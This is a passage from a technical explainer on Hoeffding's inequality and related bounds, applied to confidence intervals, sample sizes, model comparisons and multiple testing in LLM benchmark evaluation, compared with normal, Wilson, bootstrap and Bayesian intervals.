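which is also zero at t = 0. Differentiating again gives

f″(t) = 1/(r(1 − r)), with r = μ̄ + t.

Since r(1 − r) is at most 1/4, the second derivative of f is at least 4. Integrating twice from zero gives f(t) ≥ 2t², and so e^{−n·D(r‖μ̄)} ≤ e^{−2nt²}. The inequality D(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)² is standard in learning theory; *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019), for example, lists it as a lemma.

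Near one half the two bounds almost coincide. For 100 items with an average mean of 0.5, the bound on a sample average of 0.6 or more is 0.135 from e^{−2nt²} and 0.134 from relative entropy, because r(1 − r) stays between 0.24 and 0.25 over the whole stretch from 0.5 to 0.6. They separate when the average mean is close to 0 or 1. With 1,000 items, μ̄ = 0.9 and t = 0.05:

| Deviation | e^{−2nt²} | Relative entropy |
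|---|---|---|
| X̄ of 0.95 or more | 0.0067 | 0.00000006 |
| X̄ of 0.85 or less | 0.0067 | 0.000005 |

The second row uses the reversed scores 1 − X_i, so the bound becomes e^{−n·D(μ̄−t‖μ̄)}. The rows differ because 0.95 is closer to the maximum score of 1, where scores vary less.

Hoeffding's theorem also contains a bound between the two. If μ̄ is at least one half, r(1 − r) only shrinks as r rises above μ̄, so f″ is at least 1/(μ̄(1 − μ̄)), and

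Pr[X̄ ≥ μ̄ + t] ≤ e^{−nt²/(2μ̄(1−μ̄))}.

In the example, this bounds the probability of an average score of 0.95 or more at about one in a million. The exponent is the same as in the normal approximation for n right-or-wrong items that all have mean μ̄. Gerbessiotis reports that when μ̄ is below one half, the factor 1/(2μ̄(1 − μ̄)) in front of nt² becomes ln((1 − μ̄)/μ̄)/(1 − 2μ̄).

The relative-entropy bound can be exact at the top of the scale. As t approaches 1 − μ̄, the bound tends to μ̄^n, which is the probability of a perfect score on n right-or-wrong items with equal means. For 100 items with mean 0.5, that is 8 × 10^{−31}, while e^{−2nt²} gives 2 × 10^{−22}.

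The disadvantage of the relative-entropy bound is that it depends on μ̄, the number the developer is trying to estimate. It limits how likely a sampled average of 0.95 or higher would be if μ̄ were 0.9, for example, so finding an interval requires checking every possible μ̄ against the observed average. The bound e^{−2nt²} doesn't depend on μ̄, so it can be solved directly for the half-width t.

### Unequal means make the score steadier

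Both proofs show that unequal means do no harm. For right-or-wrong scores they actually help, and the variance shows why. Each item has variance μ_i(1 − μ_i), and variances of independent scores add, so

Var[S] = Σμ_i − Σμ_i² = nμ̄ − Σμ_i².

The sum of squares splits around the average mean, Σμ_i² = nμ̄² + Σ(μ_i − μ̄)², because the cross term 2μ̄·Σ(μ_i − μ̄) is zero. Hence

Var[S] = nμ̄(1 − μ̄) − Σ(μ_i − μ̄)².

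The first term is the variance of a binomial count with n trials and success probability μ̄. The second term subtracts the spread of the item means. In the mix of 1,000 questions with μ̄ = 0.715, the first term is 203.8 and the second is 94.8, leaving a variance of 109. The standard deviation of the score is 1.0 points, compared with 1.4 for a test of 1,000 equally hard questions with the same average. If every item mean is 0 or 1, the variance is zero and every run gives the same score.

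Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, compare this with survey sampling, where taking a fixed number of people from each community gives a less variable estimate than taking them all from one group. A fixed test is similar because each easy and hard item appears exactly once in every run. Partial credit can only lower the variance further.

A smaller variance doesn't by itself prove that large deviations are rarer. Hoeffding had settled that question for right-or-wrong scores seven years before he published his inequality.

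### Hoeffding's theorems of 1956

Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, held the average success probability fixed and asked which individual probabilities make the expected value of a function of S, the number of successes, largest or smallest. If a function g is strictly convex, meaning that its steps g(k + 1) − g(k) keep growing as k increases, then E[g(S)] is largest if and only if all the success probabilities are equal. Examples of such functions are k² and e^{hk} for positive h.

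A short argument with two items explains it. Let their means be a and b, and let R be the number of right answers on all the other items. The two items add 0, 1 or 2 to R with probabilities (1 − a)(1 − b), a + b − 2ab and ab. Collecting terms,

E[g(S)] = E[g(R)] + (a + b)·E[g(R + 1) − g(R)] + ab·E[g(R + 2) − 2g(R + 1) + g(R)].

If a and b move closer together while a + b stays fixed, only the product ab changes, and it rises, for instance from 0.09 when the means are 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.25 when both are 0.5. The last expectation is positive for a strictly convex g, so E[g(S)] rises too. Whenever two means are unequal, E[g(S)] can therefore be increased without changing their average, so it must be largest when all the means are equal.

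Taking g(k) = (k − nμ̄)² gives the variance result, and taking g(k) = e^{hk} gives the bound (1 − μ̄ + μ̄e^h)^n from the uncentred proof. That proof's use of the logarithm's concavity is therefore a special case of a much more general result.

Hoeffding's other theorem says that, for a given μ̄ and whole numbers b and c with b ≤ nμ̄ ≤ c, the chance that S is from b to c is smallest if and only if all the success probabilities are equal (except when the interval runs from 0 to n and the chance is always 1). For 100 items with average mean 0.5, the chance of 41 to 59 right answers is 94.3% if every item has mean 0.5, and 99.8% if half have mean 0.9 and half have 0.1. *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009) describes the binomial, the case of equal probabilities, as the least concentrated of all such counts with the same expectation.

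The means of the same 100 items spread further apart from row to row of the table, but their average is always 0.5. The last column is the exact chance of 60 or more right answers.

| Item means | Standard deviation of S | Chance of 60 or more |
|---|---|---|
| all 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.028 |
| half 0.7, half 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.019 |
| half 0.8, half 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.0086 |
| half 0.9, half 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.00085 |
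| half 1, half 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.135 for every row. That is almost five times the exact chance in the first row and about 160 times in the 0.9/0.1 row. Most of the gap in the 0.9/0.1 row comes from not knowing the item means. If we knew them, we could put the true factors into the exponential method and choose h again, which gives a bound of 0.0048.

The steady fall down the last column is an example of a general result. Tang and Tang review later work that compares any two sets of means with the same average. One set is more spread out than another, in the sense of majorization, if for every k its k smallest means add up to no more than the other set's k smallest. The more spread-out set has the smaller chance of a large deviation, as long as the cut-off is a few answers away from the expected count.

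### Where equal means stop being the worst case

That last condition is needed. The event "60 or more right" corresponds to a function g that is 0 up to 59 and 1 from 60 on, which isn't convex. For this g, the last expectation in the two-item formula is Pr[R = 58] − Pr[R = 59]. Tang and Tang cite a result of Darroch that the most likely value of such a count lies within 1 of its mean. The mean of R is about 49 here, so the probabilities are already falling by 58 and the difference is positive. Making the two means equal therefore raises the chance of 60 or more right.

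When the cut-off is close to the expected count, unequal means can make a high score more likely than equal means do, instead of less likely. Suppose a test has two items with an average mean of 0.3. The chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.7² = 51% if both means are 0.3, but 60% if one is 0.6 and the other is 0. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) states the full theorem, which shows that equal means can fail to be the worst case only when the cut-off is less than one answer above the expected count. In this example, the expected count is 0.6 and the cut-off is 1. The range of exceptions is narrow, but Mattner and Tasto (2014) showed in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* that it is enough to invalidate some one-sided binomial intervals. Hoeffding's 1963 inequality has no such exception,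 and it gives an upper bound of 85% in the two-item example.

Outside that gap, the exact binomial probability is a valid bound for right-or-wrong scores with unequal means. For 60 or more correct out of 100, it gives 0.028 instead of 0.135.

With partial credit, the true chance can exceed the binomial probability. Suppose one item always scores 0.5 and another scores 0.5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. Their average mean is 0.45, and their total reaches 1 80% of the time, but two right-or-wrong items with mean 0.45 give at least one right answer only 70% of the time. Bentkus proved in 2004 that for independent scores between 0 and 1, with any means, the chance that the sum reaches a whole number x is at most e = 2.718… times the binomial chance with the average mean. For a total of 60 or more on 100 items with an average mean of 0.5, this bound is 0.077.

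His argument also gives a sharper figure, and it is the proof of Hoeffding's inequality with a different curve. Instead of an exponential, draw a ramp that is 0 up to a total of 58 and then rises by one half per point, so that it reaches 1 at 60. The ramp is never below the indicator of the event, and it is convex. Replacing every score by a right-or-wrong score and every mean by μ̄ can therefore only raise its expected value. For a binomial count B with n = 100 and success probability 0.5,

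Pr[S ≥ 60] ≤ E[max(0, B − 58)]/2 = 0.057.

*On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method* (Pelekis, Ramon and Wang, 2015) proves that no non-negative, increasing convex curve gives a better bound than the best ramp. The paper also replaces Bentkus's factor of e with one that falls below 2 for large deviations and is 1.75 at 70 or more out of 100. Finding the exact worst case for a given list of item means is harder. Pelekis, Ramon and Wang called it a notorious problem and knew of no solution.

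These refinements need a computer and a value for μ̄, and in this example they reduce the bound of 0.135 by a factor of two or three. None requires equal means.

### No bound on any single item

Everything above concerns the average mean μ̄. Suppose the 100 items with means 0.9 and 0.1 give a sample average of 0.5. With t = 0.14, the two-sided bound is 2e^{−3.92}, or 4%, so the interval from 0.36 to 0.64 has 96% confidence. It contains μ̄ = 0.5 but none of the 100 item means.

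A narrower interval for the average wouldn't help much in estimating a single item's mean. Changing one item's mean from 0 to 1 moves the average of 100 means by only 0.01, so an interval several hundredths wide is compatible with almost any value for that item. The item's own score adds very little, because with n = 1 the two-sided bound 2e^{−2t²} is still 27% at t = 1, the largest deviation possible.

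To learn about one item, the developer has to run that item many times. A hundred independent attempts at the same question give a hundred scores with the same mean, and the inequality bounds the distance between their average and μ_i. The inequality also applies to a group of items chosen before the run. The average score over 50 geometry questions gives an interval for the average of their 50 means, with n = 50 in the exponent, but not for the mean of any single question.

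## How many samples does a given precision require?

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error of t or more to 2e^{−2nt²}. Setting this limit equal to the failure probability α and solving for t gives the half-width of a confidence interval:

t = √(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

Solving for n instead gives the number of scores the developer needs for a chosen half-width:

n ≥ ln(2/α)/(2t²).

At 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69. For 1,000 questions, t = √(3.69/2,000) = 0.043, so a score of 72% has an interval of 67.7% to 76.3%. Chebyshev's inequality gave 65% to 79%. Neither formula contains the item means or the score, so the developer can choose n before the model answers any questions.

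| Number of scores n | Half-width at 95% | Half-width at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.195 |
| 185 | 0.10 | 0.143 |
| 738 | 0.05 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| 4,612 | 0.02 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 18,445 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

The bound depends on n and t only through nt², so halving t requires four times as many scores to keep the same bound. Reducing t from 5 points to 1 point requires 25 times as many.

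Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra scores, because the required number grows with the logarithm of 1/α. For a half-width of 0.05, cutting α from 5% to 0.1% raises the requirement from 738 scores to 1,521, and cutting it to one in a million raises it to 2,902. Chebyshev's inequality requires 2,000 scores at 5% and 100,000 at 0.1%.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) applies these formulas to preference data. Each item is a prompt with two responses, one of which a reference (such as a group of human raters) prefers. The score is 1 if the model also ranks that response higher. A model that agrees on 720 of 1,000 pairs has an agreement rate of 72%, give or take 4.3 percentage points, as in the developer's test. Li notes that the bound doesn't account for problems such as wrong labels, contaminated data and repeated selection on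 the same benchmark.

The number n counts the independent scores in the average, which can be more or fewer than the questions on the test. Eight runs of a 100-question benchmark give 800 scores, enough for a half-width of 0.05 around the average of the 100 item means. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) points out that recall, the share of true positives a classifier finds, averages only over the positive cases. If a quarter of the texts are positive, getting the 738 positive cases needed for the same half-width requires labelling about 2,950 texts.

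For scores with a range of length b − a, the half-width at a given n is b − a times larger, and the n required for a given half-width is (b − a)² times larger. Li also considers the average margin by which a model prefers one response to the other. If margins lie in an interval of length 2, estimating their mean to within 0.1 takes 738 pairs, since 0.1 is 5% of the range. Margins computed from log-probabilities are unbounded, so the developer has to clip them first, and the bound then applies to the mean of the clipped margins.

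### One-sided limits and pass marks

A pass mark needs only a one-sided bound. If a model must average at least 70%, the developer can spend the whole of α on a lower limit for μ̄, and the 2 disappears from the logarithm:

μ̄ ≥ X̄ − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), with confidence 1 − α.

With 1,000 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039. A score of 72% gives a lower limit of 68.1%, which is too low to show that the average mean is at least 70%. The developer needs at least 739 right answers to show that.

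That rule protects against passing a bad model but it also fails many good ones. A model with an average mean of 0.735 would miss the mark more often than not. To limit both errors, the developer has to say how good a model must be before failing it counts as a mistake. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) works this out for a test that flags AI-written text. Let Δ be the gap between the two averages the test should tell apart, and put the cut-off halfway between them. A wrong verdict then takes a deviation of Δ/2, which has probability at most e^{−nΔ²/2} in either direction. So

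n ≥ (2/Δ²) · max{ln(1/α), ln(1/β)}

is enough, where β is the allowed chance of failing a good model. To separate 0.70 from 0.75 with both errors at 5%, the developer needs 2,397 questions and a cut-off of 0.725.

With unequal error limits, the midpoint wastes questions. Moving the cut-off so that each error exactly uses up its allowance gives

n ≥ (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² / (2Δ²).

For α = 5% and β = 20%, that is 1,800 questions with a cut-off of about 0.729.

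Upper limits work the same way and suit error rates and measures of harm. *COIN* (2025), a method for question-answering systems that may decline to answer, derives one for the system's failure rate, next to an exact binomial limit. (For rare failures, and above all when the test finds none, the exact limit is much lower.)

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a one-sided limit into training. They split the data in two and train a candidate model on one part, rewarding helpfulness and restricting harm. A separate cost model then scores the harmfulness of the candidate's responses to the held-out prompts. If the upper limit on the average cost is below a threshold, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". The chance of returning a model whose average cost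 is too high is at most α.

Their experiments use a limit based on Student's t-distribution, which assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. An appendix gives the Hoeffding version, X̄ + (b − a)√(ln(1/α)/(2n)). With their settings, 4,000 held-out prompts and α = 0.1, the Hoeffding margin is 1.7% of the cost range. This could still matter relative to the thresholds, which run from 0 down to −12 in one experiment. If the costs spanned 30 units, the margin would be about half a unit. If the cost model's outputs had no fixed limits, they would have to be clipped before the bound applied.

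The empirical check is weak because every candidate in the 30 trials passed the safety test. The method never returned an unsafe model, but the trials don't show whether the test would have stopped one. The guarantee also assumes that the cost model measures harm correctly and that users' prompts resemble the held-out ones.

### Weighted averages

When items carry different weights w_i that add up to 1, each term w_i X_i has a range of length w_i(b_i − a_i). Substituting these lengths into the general inequality, as MathWorld states it, gives

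t = √( (ln(2/α)/2) · Σw_i²(b_i − a_i)² ).

With equal weights of 1/n and scores between 0 and 1, the sum is n × 1/n² = 1/n, which gives the earlier formula. For other weights, 1/Σw_i² is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same half-width.

Many leaderboards average the results of several benchmarks with equal weight, however many questions each one has. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examine such an average of GSM8K, a set of 1,319 maths problems, and MMLU, a set of 14,042 knowledge questions. Each GSM8K item has weight 0.5/1,319 and each MMLU item 0.5/14,042, so

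Σw_i² = 0.25/1,319 + 0.25/14,042 = 0.000207.

The half-width is 2.0 points, the same as for about 4,800 equally weighted items. Weighting all 15,361 items equally would give 1.1 points. GSM8K has 8.6% of the items but accounts for 91% of the sum of squared weights. Yang and Chen estimated the variance of the combined score for a family of five related models and also found that GSM8K accounted for 91% of it.

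Giving each benchmark a number of scores proportional to its weight brings Σw_i² back to 1/n. Here that would mean about 7,680 scores on each benchmark, with several runs of every GSM8K problem.

The Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine evaluations with weights from 5% to 15%. Seven of them, worth 70% of the index, are averages of scores from 0 to 1 over 3,161 attempts in all. The other two are a rating from pairwise comparisons and a mix of accuracy and hallucination rates. The Hoeffding half-width for the seven evaluations' combined contribution is 2.3 points on the 100-point index. Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15% and only 210 attempts at 70 tasks, accounts for 38% of Σw_i², the largest share. Adding attempts there would narrow the interval much more than adding them to HLE-Diamond, whose 1,000 questions account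 for under 4%.

### Two models on the same items

Suppose the developer runs two models, A and B, on the same 1,000 questions and wants an interval for the difference between their average means. The difference between the two sample averages is a sum of 2,000 terms, 1,000 of the form X_i/1,000 and 1,000 of the form −Y_i/1,000. If all 2,000 answers are independent, the squared ranges add up to 2,000/1,000² = 0.002, and

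t = √(3.69/2 × 0.002) = 0.061.

This is √2 times the half-width for one model. For samples of sizes m and n, a corollary in Hoeffding's 1963 paper replaces 1/n with 1/m + 1/n. This is again the sum of the squared ranges: the m terms with range 1/m contribute m × 1/m² = 1/m, and the other n terms, with range 1/n, contribute 1/n.

Answers from separate runs of the two models can count as independent even though both models face the same hard questions, because the mean score on each question already reflects its difficulty.

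Independence fails if a grader looks at both answers together, for example, or if the two models use the same random numbers. The developer can then work with the paired differences D_i = X_i − Y_i, which only need to be independent from one question to the next. Each D_i lies between −1 and 1, a range of 2. The squared ranges add up to 1,000 × 4/1,000² = 0.004, so

t = √(3.69/2 × 0.004) = 0.086.

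Pairing makes the interval wider here because the bound uses only the range. For two independent scores, Hoeffding's lemma gives a factor of e^{h²/8} each, or e^{h²/4} together. For the paired difference D_i, which has a range of 2, it gives e^{4h²/8} = e^{h²/2}. The larger factor allows for the worst kind of dependence, in which B is right exactly when A is wrong. If the item means are one half, D_i then has variance 1, twice its variance when the answers are independent.

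Real models usually agree on most questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed models with their originals on 1,707 combinations of model and task. On MMLU, the typical pair gave different results (one right, one wrong) on 14% of the items. By Singh's calculation, showing that two such models are within 2 points of each other takes 2,164 items if their results are compared item by item, and 7,727 if this pairing is ignored. Across benchmarks, pairing cut the number of items needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7.

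Singh's figures use a normal approximation and the observed disagreement rate instead of the worst case. The range-only bound can't use that rate. For a half-width of 2 points, it needs 9,223 items if the answers are independent and 18,445 if the developer bounds paired differences. Guaranteed bounds that make use of a small variance need fewer items than the range-only bound, but more than Singh's figures.

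Small gaps between models are therefore hard to establish by any of these methods. Yang and Chen tested 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard beats the model ranked just below it, and only three passed a standard test. Singh found that two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them.

### Many scores at once

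When a report gives 20 separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true mean can be much larger than 5%. If each interval missed exactly 5% of the time, independently of the others, that chance would be 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The usual fix is to split α. If each of K intervals has failure probability α/K, the chance that any of them misses is at most the sum of the K separate chances, which is α. Putting α/K in place of α gives

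t = √(ln(2K/α)/(2n)).

For 20 intervals to hold together with 95% confidence (K = 20, α = 0.05), the logarithm in the bound rises from ln 40 = 3.69 to ln 800 = 6.68. With 1,000 questions per score, the half-width grows from 0.043 to 0.058. A half-width of 0.05 takes 1,337 questions per score instead of 738. For a thousand scores with 1,000 questions each, the half-width would be 0.073.

This argument, the union bound, holds however the K scores depend on each other. The 20 models can answer the same questions, or the 20 scores can come from a single set of answers. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) considers a model that attempts every problem n times and the share of problems it solves at least once, at least twice, and so on. These shares are strongly related, and the problems have unequal success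 probabilities, but Hoeffding intervals with α split among them still cover all the shares together.

If the developer compares 20 models with one another, there are 190 differences to cover. With 1,000 questions and answers treated as independent, the half-width must be 0.095 for the bounds on all 190 differences to hold at once, so only gaps of almost ten points or more are safe to report.

### Picking the best of several

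Splitting α also deals with selection. Suppose 20 variants of a model all have an item mean of 0.7 on each of 1,000 questions. By chance, the best score will typically be about 72.7%. An ordinary interval for the winner ignores that the developer picked it for its high score. Simultaneous limits avoid this problem because limits that hold for all candidates also hold for whichever one wins (*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, 2026).

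*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) derives the one-sided form for lower limits alone, with ln(K/α) in the formula. The best of 20 variants, with a score of 72%, then has a lower limit of 66.5%, compared with 68.1% for a model tested alone. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026), the K candidates are 100 possible confidence thresholds, and α is 0.10. Compared with one threshold, this raises the logarithm from ln 10 = 2.3 to ln 1,000 = 6.9, so the same precision needs three times as much data.

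A developer may also want to choose among settings on grounds other than the score. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a procedure that tests every setting against a limit on its error rate and keeps those that pass. Since the guarantee covers the whole set of passing settings, the developer can then choose the cheapest or the fastest.

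Instead of splitting α, the developer can pick the winner on one set of questions and test it once on another, and the second score needs no correction. If half of the n = 1,000 questions are held out for the final test, the one-sided margin is √(ln(1/α)/n), compared with √(ln(K/α)/(2n)) when every variant is scored on the full set and α is split. The two margins are equal when K = 1/α, which is 20 at 95% confidence. With more candidates, holding out half the questions gives the smaller margin, but the choice of winner is less reliable.

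If the goal is to estimate the average mean over these particular 1,000 questions, the winner can be rerun on them instead of on new questions. The new scores are independent and have the same item means, so the margin returns to 0.039.

Outsiders often don't know K, the number of variants tested. According to Yang and Chen, Meta tested 27 private variants of its Llama 4 model on a comparison platform before one release and published the best. A reader who doesn't know K can instead calculate how large it could be before a claim no longer holds. The limit is K ≤ α·e^{2nt²}, where t is the distance between the reported score and the level claimed. If a company reports 76% on 1,000 questions and claims an average mean of at least 70%, the claim holds at 95% confidence for up to 66 variants. With a score of 75%, it holds for only 7.

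Yang and Chen do a similar calculation for leaderboard margins, using a normal model that accounts for the similarity between variants. In their scenarios, 27 related variants inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones. The union bound ignores this similarity, but even using K = 5 instead of 27 would reduce the one-sided margin by only 14%.

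## How much wider is the Hoeffding interval than common error bars?

A score of 72% on 1,000 questions has a 95% Hoeffding interval of 67.7% to 76.3%. When AI developers publish error bars, they usually base them on the central limit theorem, which gives 69.2% to 74.8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists Miller's guide and Meta's Llama 3 report among the works that recommend or use such error bars.

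### The normal interval

A normal variable, which X̄ approximately is on a long test, lands within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The developer doesn't know the standard deviation of X̄, so they estimate it from the scores. The sample variance is

V = Σ(X_i − X̄)² / (n − 1),

and √(V/n) is the standard error, the estimated standard deviation of X̄. The 95% normal interval is

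X̄ ± 1.96 · √(V/n).

For right-or-wrong scores, V equals X̄(1 − X̄) times n/(n − 1). With 720 right answers out of 1,000, the standard error is 0.0142 and the half-width is 0.028.

The interval is approximate for two reasons. The central limit theorem is exact only in the limit as n grows, and for any finite n the distribution of X̄ is somewhat skewed unless the item means are balanced around one half. The standard error is also estimated from the same scores, so a lucky run on an easy test produces both a high average and a short error bar.

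Both problems are worst near 0% and 100%. A model with a mean of 0.99 on each of 100 questions gets all of them right 37% of the time. V is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, which misses 0.99. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only about 63% of the time. On shorter tests the interval can also extend outside 0–100%, as it does for 17, 18 or 19 right answers out of 20. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results, from a 20-question tool-use benchmark and a 15-problem mathematics competition.

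### Wilson and bootstrap intervals

The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids the estimated standard error. It contains every success probability p for which the observed score is within 1.96 of the standard deviations that p itself implies:

|X̄ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p. With z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

( X̄ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(X̄(1 − X̄)/n + z²/(4n²)) ) / (1 + z²/n).

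The centre of the Wilson interval lies slightly closer to one half than X̄ does, and the interval never has zero width or extends below 0% or above 100%. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 100%. For 720 out of 1,000, it runs from 69.1% to 74.7%, almost the same as the normal interval. It still relies on a normal approximation, and it applies only to right-or-wrong scores.

The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. The developer draws n scores at random from the n observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, and records the average. After, say, 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded averages forms the percentile bootstrap interval. This works for partial credit and for statistics other than averages, but a resample can contain only scores from the original sample. If all the answers were right, every resample is perfect too, and the interval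 again has zero width.

### The ratio of the two half-widths

Let σ be the standard deviation of a single score, and suppose for now that every item has the same mean. Dividing the Hoeffding half-width by the normal one, the number of questions cancels:

ratio = √(ln(2/α)/2) / (z·σ),

where z is the normal multiplier for the chosen α. At 95% confidence this is 0.693/σ. The table shows it for right-or-wrong scores, with half-widths for 1,000 questions. Its last column squares the ratio, which gives the factor by which the number of questions would have to grow for the Hoeffding interval to be as short as the normal one.

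| Mean of every item | Normal half-width | Hoeffding half-width | Ratio | Factor in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 1.39 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.043 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 7.0 | 48 |

The ratio is a product of two factors:

ratio = 1/(2σ) × √(2 ln(2/α))/z.

The factor 1/(2σ) comes from assuming the worst-case variance of 1/4. It is 1 at a mean of 0.5, 1.67 at 0.9 and 5.0 at 0.99, and raising the confidence level doesn't reduce it.

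The other factor, 1.39 at 95%, is the same for every mean. It comes from the use of Markov's inequality in the proof. This part of the slack does shrink as the developer asks for more confidence:

| Failure probability α | Normal multiplier z | Hoeffding multiplier √(2 ln(2/α)) | Ratio at mean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.96 | 2.72 | 1.39 |
| 1% | 2.58 | 3.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.1% | 3.29 | 3.90 | 1.18 |
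| one in a million | 4.89 | 5.39 | 1.10 |
| one in a trillion | 7.13 | 7.53 | 1.06 |

To see why, write x for the Hoeffding multiplier, so that 2e^{−x²/2} = α. The chance that a normal variable lands more than z standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, is close to 2e^{−z²/2}/(z√(2π)) when z is large. Setting both equal to α gives

x² ≈ z² + 2 ln(z√(2π)).

The extra term grows only with the logarithm of z, so x/z tends to 1. At a mean of 0.9, the ratio tends to 1.67 instead. (For a very small α, the normal interval is itself trustworthy only if the test is very long.)

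The extra width also makes the Hoeffding interval contain the average mean more often than its stated level. On 1,000 questions, a 95% interval misses the average mean in about 0.7% of runs when every question has a mean of 0.5, and in roughly 0.001% of runs when every question has a mean of 0.9.

### Recovering the missing factor

The normal tail includes a division by z√(2π) that Hoeffding's bound lacks. According to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, nobody improved Hoeffding's 1963 bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added the missing factors to two of the theorems. Iosif Pinelis and Bentkus later did the same for a third.

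Bentkus's own bound, which is e times the tail of a binomial count, already includes the division. For a long test with an average mean of 0.5, the half-width x, in binomial standard errors, satisfies 2e · Pr[Z ≥ x] = 0.05, where Z is a standard normal variable. This gives x = 2.36, compared with 2.72 for Hoeffding and 1.96 for the normal interval, so the ratio to the normal interval falls from 1.39 to 1.20. Using the best ramp instead of the constant e lowers it to 1.19. Bentkus's method recovers about half of what the Markov step loses at 95% confidence.

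It also avoids the loss from assuming the worst-case variance, because a binomial count with a success probability of 0.9 has a variance of 0.09 per question, not 0.25. But like the relative-entropy bound, you have to check it against one candidate value of μ̄ at a time. Other guaranteed intervals estimate the variance from the scores.

### How often the common intervals miss

The normal, Wilson and bootstrap intervals have no guaranteed coverage for a test of a given length, so their real coverage has to be measured by simulating tests whose true mean is known. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. For each one they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. All the questions in a test were independent and had the same success probability. They then built intervals at 100 confidence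 levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value.

The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to its stated level at all four sample sizes.

Perfect and zero scores account for most of the shortfall. When the success probability is uniformly distributed, every number of right answers from 0 to n is equally likely, so a fraction 2/(n + 1) of tests have all answers right or all wrong. The normal and bootstrap intervals then have zero width and miss the true probability. With 100 questions, this accounts for about 1.9 of the 2.5 missing percentage points. Neither method can average more than 82% coverage with 10 questions, or more than 50% with 3. The size of the problem depends on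 the expected score, because zero-width intervals are rare for a model that gets about half the questions right and common for one that gets about 99% right.

Bayesian intervals also came close to their stated level. They start from a prior distribution for the success probability, here uniform between 0 and 1. After S right answers out of n, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S + 1, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 20 right answers out of 20, the interval is 83.9% to 99.9%.

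The main simulation favors this method because it drew the true probabilities from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which makes the average coverage correct by construction. The appendix covers harder cases, with probabilities concentrated around 0.5, 0.83 or 0.17, or fixed at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. With the concentrated distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the tests grew.

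Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals work well for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They choose not to name a minimum size because it depends on the context. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests of any size, arguing that these are as easy to compute and no worse on large tests. Their recommendation seems sound for right-or-wrong scores.

The comparison did not include Hoeffding intervals. They would have met the stated confidence level at every sample size, but they are wider. For 7 right answers out of 10, the 95% Hoeffding interval runs from 27% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%.

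### Evidence from medical imaging

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, started from the results of real models rather than an artificial uniform spread of success probabilities. They used 12 tasks that involve outlining a structure in a scan and 12 that involve classifying an image, with 19 trained models for each group, which gave 456 combinations of model and task. They fitted a smooth distribution to each combination, treated it as the truth and drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes, mostly between 10 and 250 cases.

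The outlining tasks give partial credit through scores such as the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the 228 outlining combinations, the median standard deviation of the Dice score was 0.22, less than half the maximum of 0.5, so the ratio 0.693/σ is 3.15. The study found that Hoeffding intervals for the average Dice score were typically over three times as wide as bootstrap intervals and t intervals (normal intervals with a larger multiplier for small samples). The ratio was 2 for combinations at the upper quartile of the standard deviation and 7 at the lower quartile.

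A bootstrap interval with a total width of 0.1 typically took about 50 cases for outlining and 250 for classification. A Hoeffding interval of the same width takes 738 cases for either task.

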